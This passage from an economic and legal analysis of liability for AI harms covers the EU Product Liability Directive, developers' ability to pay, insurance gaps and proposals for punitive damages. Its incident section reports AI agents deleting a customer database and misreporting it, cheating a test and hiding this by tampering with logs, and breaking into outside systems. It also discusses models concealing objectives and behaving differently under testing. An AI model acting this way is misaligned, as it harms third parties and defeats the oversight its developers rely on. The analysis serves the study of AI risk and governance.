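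If the developer hosts the model and can update it, the Directive also takes account of what became discoverable while the model was under the developer's control. A developer that sells access for three years would need to keep applying new auditing methods throughout that time. The developer of a downloadable model may have a better defense because it has less control after release, although a court might decide that publishing improved versions counts as control.

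The defense affects which kinds of research developers have an incentive to do. A developer can't rely on the defense if an expensive search with existing methods would have found the flaw, so it has a reason to pay for that search. But, as under *Feldman*, it gains nothing by inventing a new method, and publishing one makes it harder for the developer and its rivals to claim later that such flaws were impossible to discover.

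Countries can remove the defense. Finland will continue to disallow it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Any country could also exclude a particular category of product, such as frontier AI models, from the defense if it could justify this in the public interest.

A victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible, and loses the right to sue ten years after the product reached the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. It does not rise for flaws that take a long time to cause harm, so a victim cannot sue over a disposition that first does harm in the product's eleventh year on the market.

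### National laws at the deadline

All 27 member states must adopt national laws by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. In the summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that the German parliament had passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27, while Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

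Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a victim usually can't rely on it directly against a company. In a country that has missed the deadline, judges must interpret existing law to fit the Directive as far as they can, and a victim who is harmed by the delay may be able to sue the state.

The national laws will also differ somewhat, though the Directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland and Sweden have proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this. Models put on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, so courts will probably have to decide when an update is large enough to make a model a new product.

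### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Product Liability Directive does little for anyone who has to prove carelessness, such as a business that lost money. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion for those claims, the AI Liability Directive. If a victim proved that a company was at fault and that an AI system's output caused the harm, and the fault had probably influenced the output, courts would in many cases have presumed that influence. Victims would then not have had to prove what better work by the developer would have achieved, which they don't have to prove under strict liability.

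The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission blames national governments. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament on October 22, 2026, that the Commission had supported the directive but that governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Both explanations are probably true, since a law that governments have little interest in is easy to drop in a simplification drive.

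The July attack on Hugging Face has revived the argument over the directive. Socialist and Green members of the Parliament want it back, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers harm during testing and development. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members have argued that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run risky experiments. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, says the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, is enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate that act, responds that its fines punish companies but don't compensate victims, who must still prove fault and causation.

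## Can AI companies pay for the harms they might cause?

A victim who proves the defect and the cause still has to collect damages. A court can't make a company pay more than the company and its insurers have. When the damages exceed that amount, some victims aren't fully compensated, and the company has less reason to prevent the harm.

### Care when a company has less than it could owe

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell adapted the standard model of care to a company whose assets, *A*, are smaller than the harm, *h*, that an accident would cause. Under strict liability, the company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize *x + p(x)A* instead of *x + p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. It therefore takes only as much care as would be appropriate if the harm were *A*.

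Under negligence, by contrast, a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. It will meet the standard whenever doing so costs less than the cheapest way of falling short, including expected damages. This can be the case even when its assets are far below *h*.

Suppose a hidden flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and $30 million of alignment work would halve that chance. Under strict liability, a company with $4 billion would skip the work, because it can lose at most $4 billion and the work would reduce its expected liability by only $20 million. Under negligence, if the court treats the work as part of reasonable care, a company that does it owes nothing even if the harm happens. The company would then do the work, because it costs $30 million and skipping it would cost $40 million on average.

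| Company's assets | What the work saves under strict liability | What the work saves under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $8 billion | $40 million | $80 million |

The company does the work if doing so saves it at least $30 million. To save that much, it needs $6 billion of assets under strict liability but only $3 billion under negligence. This result is awkward for supporters of strict liability and helps explain why Weil also wants compulsory insurance.

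Negligence loses its advantage if victims often can't prove that the developer skipped the work or that a reasonable developer would have done it. If victims win 40% of the time, skipping the work costs the $4 billion company only $16 million on average, so the company skips the work under either rule.

Neither rule reliably keeps a dangerous system off the market. Suppose releasing the system is worth $60 million to the $4 billion company. Under strict liability, the company releases the system without doing the alignment work, because it still expects to make $20 million after damages. The release exposes the public to $100 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the company does the work and releases the system, expecting to make $30 million and leaving $50 million of expected harm. A company that had to pay in full under strict liability would not release the system.

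Limited assets also distort the choice among precautions. Suppose a company with $4 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and containing its AI system would cut the harm to $5 billion without making the disaster less likely. Containment would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the company would lose everything in either case, so under strict liability containment would save it nothing. The company has some reason to make a disaster less likely, but no reason to make it smaller unless it can get the harm below $4 billion.

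Trout mentions a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard identified in 1990. If a harm bankrupts a company, the company would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so the expected cost of care is slightly less than the amount spent. The difference is very small when disasters are rare. If the $4 billion company spends $30 million on alignment work and the harm happens regardless, it has $30 million less to hand over. The chance of that is 0.5%, so the expected saving is only $150,000.

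### What the companies have

Trout estimated in 2025 that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which has to back every policy they sell.

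Trout then asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were in between. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, but both were losing money, so their survival would have depended on investors putting in more money after a disaster.

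In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, so earlier figures for it are out of date. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand. At the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among companies other than banks, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The company had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, and press reports put the valuation it was seeking at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes it had issued to investors. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

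Less information is public about OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It relies on reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. A $20 billion judgment would have roughly doubled OpenAI's loss, so the company would probably have needed new money from investors to pay it.

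The table shows how many deaths each sum could compensate at $10 million per death. Courts often award less than that, so the money might compensate more families.

| Source of money | Amount | Deaths it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Most cover one company could buy, on Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 2,000 |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion | 13,100 |
| Spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 110,000 |
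| Valuation that Anthropic reportedly sought | $1.5–2 trillion | 150,000–200,000 |

Anthropic could therefore pay for the $10 billion harm in full, and a lack of money would no longer stop it from doing the $30 million of alignment work. The company with $4 billion is now more like a smaller developer, or one of the many firms that build products on other companies' models. But a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion at the same rate, at least five times what Anthropic hoped to be worth.

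### Who else wants the money

Anthropic's money on hand overstates what victims could collect, because the company has promised much of it to others. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one equipment lease will cost about $125.2 billion over five years and that some contracts require payment even for computing power Anthropic doesn't use. Missing certain payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

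In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually rank alongside suppliers and other unsecured creditors, and behind lenders who hold collateral. If a company with $131 billion owed victims $100 billion, and its suppliers of computing power claimed $400 billion for broken contracts, each creditor would receive about 26 cents on the dollar, ignoring what the business itself would sell for. The victims would receive about $26 billion. The suppliers' claims might be much smaller, because they could sell the computing power to someone else.

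A company that could not pay for a disaster may still have a strong incentive to avoid one. Its owners would lose their entire stake in the bankruptcy, including decades of expected profits, however little the victims received. Trout criticizes the judgment-proof model for leaving out future profits and the nonfinancial concerns of the people in charge. Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason frontier developers take too little care, contradicting both Trout's own earlier papers and Weil's argument. Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. If they would not, something other than inability to pay must be driving their behavior.

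Trout suggests that competition for customers is the main pressure that could outweigh the threat of a lawsuit. A start-up that falls behind may lose its investors and close, which is a more immediate danger than being sued over a disaster that may never happen. Computing contracts add to this pressure. Williams calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, so a long delay to make a model safer could threaten the company.

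This finding may not hold for larger losses. Trout tested the companies against $20 billion because insurers could cover about that much, but an AI system might do more damage than that. A hidden flaw may also take years to do harm, and a company that is rich when it trains the model may have failed by then. If managers think there is a 45% chance of that, work that would save the company $50 million if it survives is worth only $27.5 million to them, so they would not spend $30 million on it.

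### Insurance that may not pay

AI developers' actual insurance cover is far below Trout's ceiling. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy, though another source said the figure was much lower. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That case did not involve misalignment, but it shows that an ordinary commercial dispute can already cost a developer more than its insurers will pay.

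Anthropic told prospective investors that its current insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also doubts insurers' expertise and capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly because investors can sue over undisclosed ones, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is.

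Franzen reports that Anthropic has disclosed unlimited liability for particular third-party claims under certain agreements with the outside groups that test its models, and that it is unsure whether the liability limits in its contracts will hold up. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If that ability declines, an insurer that relies on the developer's own tests would know less about the risk each year.

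Insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, and a narrower one removes cover only for the advertising claims. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI.

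An exclusion can be hard to enforce. Insurers may struggle to prove that AI was involved in a cyberattack, for example, according to EconoFact. Under American law, the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. Hidden misalignment makes the exclusion easier to prove, though, because the victim has to prove the same thing to win. If the person who ate the bakery's bread shows that the café's purchasing agent invented the laboratory test, the café's insurer can use the same evidence to show that the exclusion applies. The café may then have no cover and little money, which gives the victim a strong reason to sue the developer instead.

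Policies without AI exclusions have gaps too. Trout thinks existing ones almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the payment for any single error, however many people sue over it. Suppose a flaw in the purchasing agent costs 1,000 people $50,000 each, and the policy pays at most $5 million for one error. If the insurer can treat the flaw as a single error, it pays only $5 million of the $50 million in losses. Insurers will often be able to argue this because every copy of a model has the same dispositions.

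### Moving the danger to a company with less to lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can usually lose only what they invested in a company. Trout considered xAI better able to pay than other start-ups in 2025 partly because Elon Musk, one of the world's richest people, backed it, but he could have let it fail and kept the rest of his fortune. A large company can use the same rule by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets, because courts seldom make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts.

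In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied how companies respond to these limits. They compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to carcinogens. Such exposure can lead to lawsuits decades later, much as a hidden flaw in an AI system might. Between 1967 and 1980, as the risk of being sued grew, small companies multiplied in the hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about 20%. Their comparison can't fully rule out other reasons for the growth of small companies in those industries.

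*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) uses a cleaner test. In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is not liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had already taken that view, so the ruling gave parents new protection only in the rest of the country. The paper compares toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups before and after the ruling. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. Plants there invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, and they did not produce more. The equivalent for an AI company would be doing less alignment work.

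Judson Boomhower studied the opposite change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Oil and gas companies in Texas must plug their wells when they finish using them, but small companies often went bankrupt first and left the state with leaking wells. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring every operator to post a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or bank that covers cleanup costs if the operator doesn't pay. The rule applied to each operator from its next annual registration renewal, so Boomhower could see what happened as it was phased in.

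About 6% of operators, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, left the industry almost at once. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest did not change theirs. Companies abandoned fewer wells and broke fewer rules that protect groundwater.

These studies are good evidence that companies take less care when others will pay for the harm, and that requiring small companies to guarantee payment makes them more careful. The evidence applies less well to frontier developers. Leaking wells and toxic emissions are familiar problems that the companies knew how to prevent, whereas a developer may not know that its model has a flaw or how to remove it. Training a frontier model also costs far more than the kind of small company that left the Texas oil fields could afford.

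The companies that fine-tune models and sell agents built on them are the closer parallel. If liability for AI harm grows, large developers could leave the riskiest uses to small firms like these, as Ringleb and Wiggins think happened with hazardous work. The allergic victim could sue the small firm, but it might not have the money to pay damages, and a case against the developer is harder to win when someone else has changed the model.

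### Expecting a rescue

A company also takes less care if it expects the government to keep it in business, an effect economists call charity hazard. If the government instead compensates victims after the company has lost everything, the company's incentive to take care stays the same, because it has nothing more to lose.

Suppose the developer in the $10 billion example has $8 billion. Under strict liability, the alignment work saves it $40 million, so it spends the $30 million the work costs. If its managers expect government loans and contracts to make up half of its losses, the work saves it only $20 million, and they don't fund it.

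Trout thinks such help is plausible because administrations of both parties have come to see the AI industry as critical to national security and the economy. Anthropic's failure would also hurt its suppliers. But political favor can be withdrawn. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. In September a federal appeals court panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports. Anthropic's managers have less reason than most to count on a rescue. Trout adds that a bailout is less likely after a disaster that is likely to provoke harsh new rules.

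Governments can also help companies less visibly, by paying to contain a disaster. Trout finds that the companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill received little lasting charity but relied on the government's emergency services and funds. An AI developer would probably need similar help to stop rogue agents from attacking a power grid. Unless the law made the developer repay the government, its managers could ignore that cost when deciding how much alignment work to do.

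## Do small harms come first, and can courts price the large ones?

When a smaller harm reveals the risk of a catastrophe whose damages could not be collected, Weil would make the developer pay for that risk. This works only if such smaller harms usually come before catastrophes and courts can put a price on a catastrophe that didn't happen.

### Would a dangerous system do something small first?

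One reason to expect near misses is that AI models do so many tasks. If a model deceives someone in one task in 100,000 and does 10 million tasks a month, it will deceive people about 100 times a month. Some of those deceptions will hurt people, and a few of those people will probably work out why.

A misaligned system may also have little reason to hide. Weil told Filan that a system with narrow goals might be willing to get caught. In the clinical trial example, the system's only goal is to get the trial results, which it already has by the time anyone discovers that it deceived patients.

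A system with larger ambitions might act too soon. Weil, drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, wrote that if such a system waits, its developer may retrain it and change its goals, but if it acts immediately, it may fail. It might scam people online for money, or take over the server it runs on, before someone shuts it down. The people it hurt could sue.

Filan worried about a more capable system that would either be harmless or do something terrible and get away with it. Such a system would handle a café's orders honestly for years, because cheating a supplier would risk exposure for almost no gain.

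Weil's proposal can work for some systems like this. Suppose a training run has a 0.9% chance of producing an impatient system that deceives people over small things, and a 0.1% chance of producing a patient one that waits and then causes a catastrophe. Nobody will be able to collect damages for the catastrophe. But if the run produces the impatient system, its victims can sue, and the punitive damages can include the 0.1% risk of catastrophe that the developer took in the same run. The proposal can therefore work even if the patient system never causes a small harm first, as long as the same training decisions would often have produced a system that did.

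The developer may be able to remove one risk without the other, though. Training that punishes every deception the developer's staff catch might cut the chance of an impatient system from 0.9% to 0.1% and leave the chance of a patient one unchanged. The developer would then be a ninth as likely to face a suit, but the risk of catastrophe would be the same. Weil accepted, in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the danger. The elasticities in the formula don't prevent this, because they only determine how much each victim receives.

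Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* that if some uninsurable risks are unlikely to produce warning shots, the scheme would not reduce them, and developers would have too little incentive to take care. In replies to readers, Weil adds that the developer's own expectations matter most. Managers who expect few near misses will expect to pay little, whether or not they are right.

Weil offers two partial remedies. A legislature could announce the rule in advance, since early cases might not get through the courts in time if AI improved very quickly. It could also require insurance, which would help if insurers took the possibility of near misses more seriously than the managers did. Weil also told Filan that the scheme could work without any near misses, if companies expected them and took enough care to avoid them.

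### What AI agents have done so far

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data, and the harm was limited to Replit's own customer.

The incidents of 2026 affected outside parties. Chris Painter, METR's president, described the largest in Senate testimony, which Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal this, partly by interfering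 with logs. Painter called the hack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network but decided not to stop the test. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

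OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the first three incidents Anthropic found. One Claude model got into an organization's production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

Weil counts an incident as a near miss only if it injured someone who can claim compensation and preventing it would normally also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

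| Incident | Would it count as a near miss? | Reported suit |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database, 2025 | Weakly, since the agent misreported what it had done but the loss was small and temporary | None |
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face and others, 2026 | Strongly, if a victim can prove a loss | One, by a nonprofit that wants no damages |
| Claude models enter outside systems during tests, 2026 | Partly, since a misconfigured connection contributed | None |

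The OpenAI case is the strongest because the agents cooperated and hid what they were doing. Training that made them less willing to do this would probably also make a catastrophe less likely. In the Anthropic cases, the cheapest precaution would have been to configure the tests correctly. That would help contain a dangerous model but wouldn't change its dispositions.

The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, the day before the Senate hearing. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The group wants a court order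 barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

Liu mentions no suit by Hugging Face or any other victim. This matters because Weil's formula multiplies the risk of catastrophe by the claimant's share of the compensable harm. A claimant who seeks no compensation has no share, so OpenAI would pay nothing for the risk it took even if the nonprofit won completely. A company that suffers a break-in may prefer a private settlement to years in court, in which case no jury would estimate the risk.

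Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators that these incidents "are our warning shots". They support the assumption that small harms come first. The agents were trying to do well on a test, a narrow goal, and they did traceable damage long before they could have done anything catastrophic. But they also tried to hide it, and OpenAI was slow to notice. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that many incidents may never become public. The known incidents are only those that somebody discovered, so they are weak evidence of how often a more careful system would succeed in hiding.

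Publicity also makes punitive damages easier to win under existing law, which requires malice or recklessness. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance under hacking law, and the same reasoning applies to recklessness. A victim of the OpenAI agents could point to the June 27 alert, and a victim of the next incident could point to all the earlier ones. Publicity doesn't help the first people hurt by a truly hidden flaw, because the developer had no warning to ignore.

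### Estimating the risk without hindsight

If a victim did sue over a near miss, the jury would have to estimate *N*, the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. It would first have to decide how large a disaster must be to count, then base its estimate mainly on model evaluations.

Weil told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, although he treated harm of up to $1 trillion as insurable in his law review article. He would start with a low threshold and let the developer prove it could buy more cover. A 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster would then add $500 million to *N* for a developer with $10 billion of cover, but nothing for one with $100 billion, because compensatory damages would deal with that risk.

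Tests put only loose limits on the rest. Suppose testers give a system 10,000 chances to escape human control, and it takes none of them. They can then be 95% confident that it would take such a chance less than about three times in 10,000. If a real attempt had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the system got one real opportunity, the risk of extinction could be anything from zero to three in 100,000. At $10 million per life for 8 billion people, *N* could be anything from zero to $2.4 trillion. Even this range assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test, and some models don't.

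The jury also has to estimate the risk as it stood at release, ignoring what has happened since. Suppose that when a developer released its system, a reasonable estimate of the chance of a $2 trillion disaster was one in 2,000, so *N* was $1 billion. By the time of the trial, the system has lied to some patients, the developer has switched it off, and there has been no disaster. A juror who estimates the chance of disaster at that point will put it at zero, and the developer will pay nothing for the risk it took. This would happen in every case, because people can sue only if the legal system has survived. Another juror might think the lying was obviously foreseeable, put the chance of disaster at one in 20, and arrive at $100 billion.

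Before the release, the developer could act only on what it knew or could have found out, so only a risk estimate based on that information gives it the right incentive. Weil would still let the failure count as evidence of what the estimate should have been. If the system deceived patients in a way that a standard test would have revealed, the developer should have estimated a higher risk.

People find this kind of reasoning difficult. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged the decision before any flood thought the precaution was necessary, compared with more than half of those who knew a flood had followed. Jurors in a near-miss case know about an injury but also that the catastrophe never came, so it's hard to predict whether hindsight would make them more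 or less likely to find a precaution necessary.

### Trout's four objections

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout raised four objections to Weil's proposal for punitive damages. Trout would instead charge developers a fee in advance. Weil had already addressed most of the objections in the conversation with Filan a few months earlier.

| Trout's objection | Weil's position |
|---|---|
| Using punitive damages in this way is unprecedented, may be unconstitutional, and would change all of tort law | Courts are unlikely to do it on their own, but a legislature could |
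| Smaller harms connected to the catastrophe may be hard to find | This is a real worry, but the scheme needs only a few, and even if one system never has a near miss, a slightly different one might |
| Courts' estimates will be improvised, will vary widely and will ignore much of what experts know | Random errors do little damage as long as juries aren't biased in one direction |
| The awards will give developers such an unclear signal that they may spend money on lawyers instead of safety | The elasticities in the formula raise the award when preventing the injury would also reduce the larger risk |

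Random errors in jury awards average out only if the developer can pay whatever the jury decides. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $190 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $50 billion would pay either $10 billion or $50 billion, which is $30 billion on average. Awards that are too high can't make up for those that are too low, because the developer can't pay the excess.

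The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting the guesswork with a checklist of features that could make an AI disaster more likely. Punitive damages would rise by a fixed formula with each feature present in the accident. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary because it weights every feature equally and many features aren't simply present or absent. A court would still have to decide whether a system was "self-improving", for example. Weil would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the real risk, and a legislature could write one into law, but he doesn't think anybody knows enough yet to design it.

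The elasticities are a weak answer to the objection about lawyers. If a $20 million legal team cuts the chance of losing a $1 billion award from 50% to 40%, it saves the developer $100 million in expected damages. Any large claim creates this incentive, but the incentive is stronger when the award depends on estimates that a good lawyer can attack. Trout argues that a fee announced in advance is a much clearer signal. That is probably true, but a fee based on computing power encourages the developer to train a smaller model rather than a better aligned one.

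### An award too large to collect

Weil asked Filan to imagine a system that had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk adds $1 billion to *N* and the second adds $80 billion, so nearly all of the punitive damages would be for extinction, the far less likely event.

An $80 billion award would be four times the most insurance Trout thinks any company could buy. It would also be about 60% of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand when it filed to go public, and Anthropic has promised much of that money to its suppliers. Most developers have far less. Punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for harm that nobody could collect compensation for, but victims might not be able to collect an award this large either.

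The award may also need to be much larger than *N*. A developer pays only if a near miss happens and the claimants win. If the chance of both is one in four, the award must be $320 billion for the developer's expected payment to be $80 billion. The table shows how likely a successful near-miss suit must be for a developer with $131 billion to face the full charge.

| Chance that the system causes extinction | *N* | Chance of a successful near-miss suit needed |
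|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | $8 billion | 6% |
| One in a million | $80 billion | 61% |
| One in 100,000 | $800 billion | Impossible |

The proposal therefore works only if near misses are likely when the danger is greatest. It also stops working as the danger grows. If alignment work cut the chance of extinction from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, it would prevent $7.2 trillion of expected harm, but a near miss would bankrupt the developer in either case, so the lower risk would save it no money. Weil acknowledged to Filan that if the chance of extinction were very high, the award would be too big to collect. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this, because no insurer could pay either.

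In almost every American state, the family of someone who dies can sue for their own losses and for what the person suffered before dying, but not for the value of the life to the person who lost it. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no surviving family and no suffering to compensate, so on a strictly literal reading the damages for human extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court that had accepted the rest of the argument would reach that result, but would prefer legislatures to change the rule.

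### What the Constitution allows

The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages, partly because companies should have fair notice of how severe a penalty they might face. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor named Ira Gore had bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. The jury put Gore's loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, which corresponded to about 1,000 repainted cars that BMW had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court cut this to $2 million, and the Supreme Court found even that "grossly excessive". It told courts to consider three things:

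- how reprehensible the conduct was
- how the punitive damages compare with the harm, or potential harm, to the claimant
- what fines the law imposes for similar conduct

The Court was more specific about the comparison in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a customer, exposing him to a much larger judgment. The Utah courts awarded the customer and his wife $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. When compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount. The Utah courts later reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

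*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is the most serious obstacle for Weil. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people who aren't parties to the case, since the company has no chance to defend itself against their claims. The jury may consider the danger to other people when it decides how reprehensible the conduct was. But the potential harm that counts in the ratio is potential harm to the claimant. (Oregon's courts upheld the $79.5 million anyway, on other grounds, so the rule may be easier to state than to enforce.)

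Nearly all of *N* is potential harm to people who aren't in court. A patient from the clinical trial would also die in a human extinction, but a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life valued at $10 million is worth only $10. A judge could let the jury treat the near miss as making the developer's conduct worse, much as criminal law punishes attempted murder more severely than assault, a comparison Weil made when talking to Filan. But under the current rules, the judge probably couldn't let the jury make the developer pay for the expected deaths of 8 billion people.

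The ratios would also change the developer's incentives. Take the earlier example of a system with $100 million of compensable harm and $1 billion of uninsurable risk, where a filter would halve only the compensable harm and alignment work would halve both. Suppose courts capped punitive damages at nine times the loss.

| Precaution | Developer's bill under Weil's formula | Bill with a nine-to-one limit |
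|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Filter | $1.05 billion | $500 million |
| Alignment work | $550 million | $500 million |

Without the limit, alignment work saves the developer 11 times as much as the filter, but with it the two save the same amount, because the punitive damages then depend only on the compensable harm. The developer would choose the cheaper one, as it would without punitive damages. A one-to-one limit has the same effect with smaller numbers. State law can be stricter. Florida, for example, generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater.

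Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court's concern about notice, because developers would know the rule before they trained their systems. The statute could also set fines for near misses, which would help when courts compare damages with other penalties. It's less clear that a statute could get around the ban on punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A legislature could avoid the problem by having the state collect the money as a fine or a fee, but that would be much closer to Trout's scheme than to a lawsuit.

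### Raising damages when most injurers escape

An older economic argument for punitive damages requires no estimate of catastrophe. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability. This is Shavell's rule of dividing the loss *h* by the chance *q* of having to pay for it, which makes the punitive part *h* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. A company that pays 40% of the time should owe punitive damages of 1.5 times the loss. One that is certain to pay should owe none, however badly it behaved, and its wealth should make no difference.

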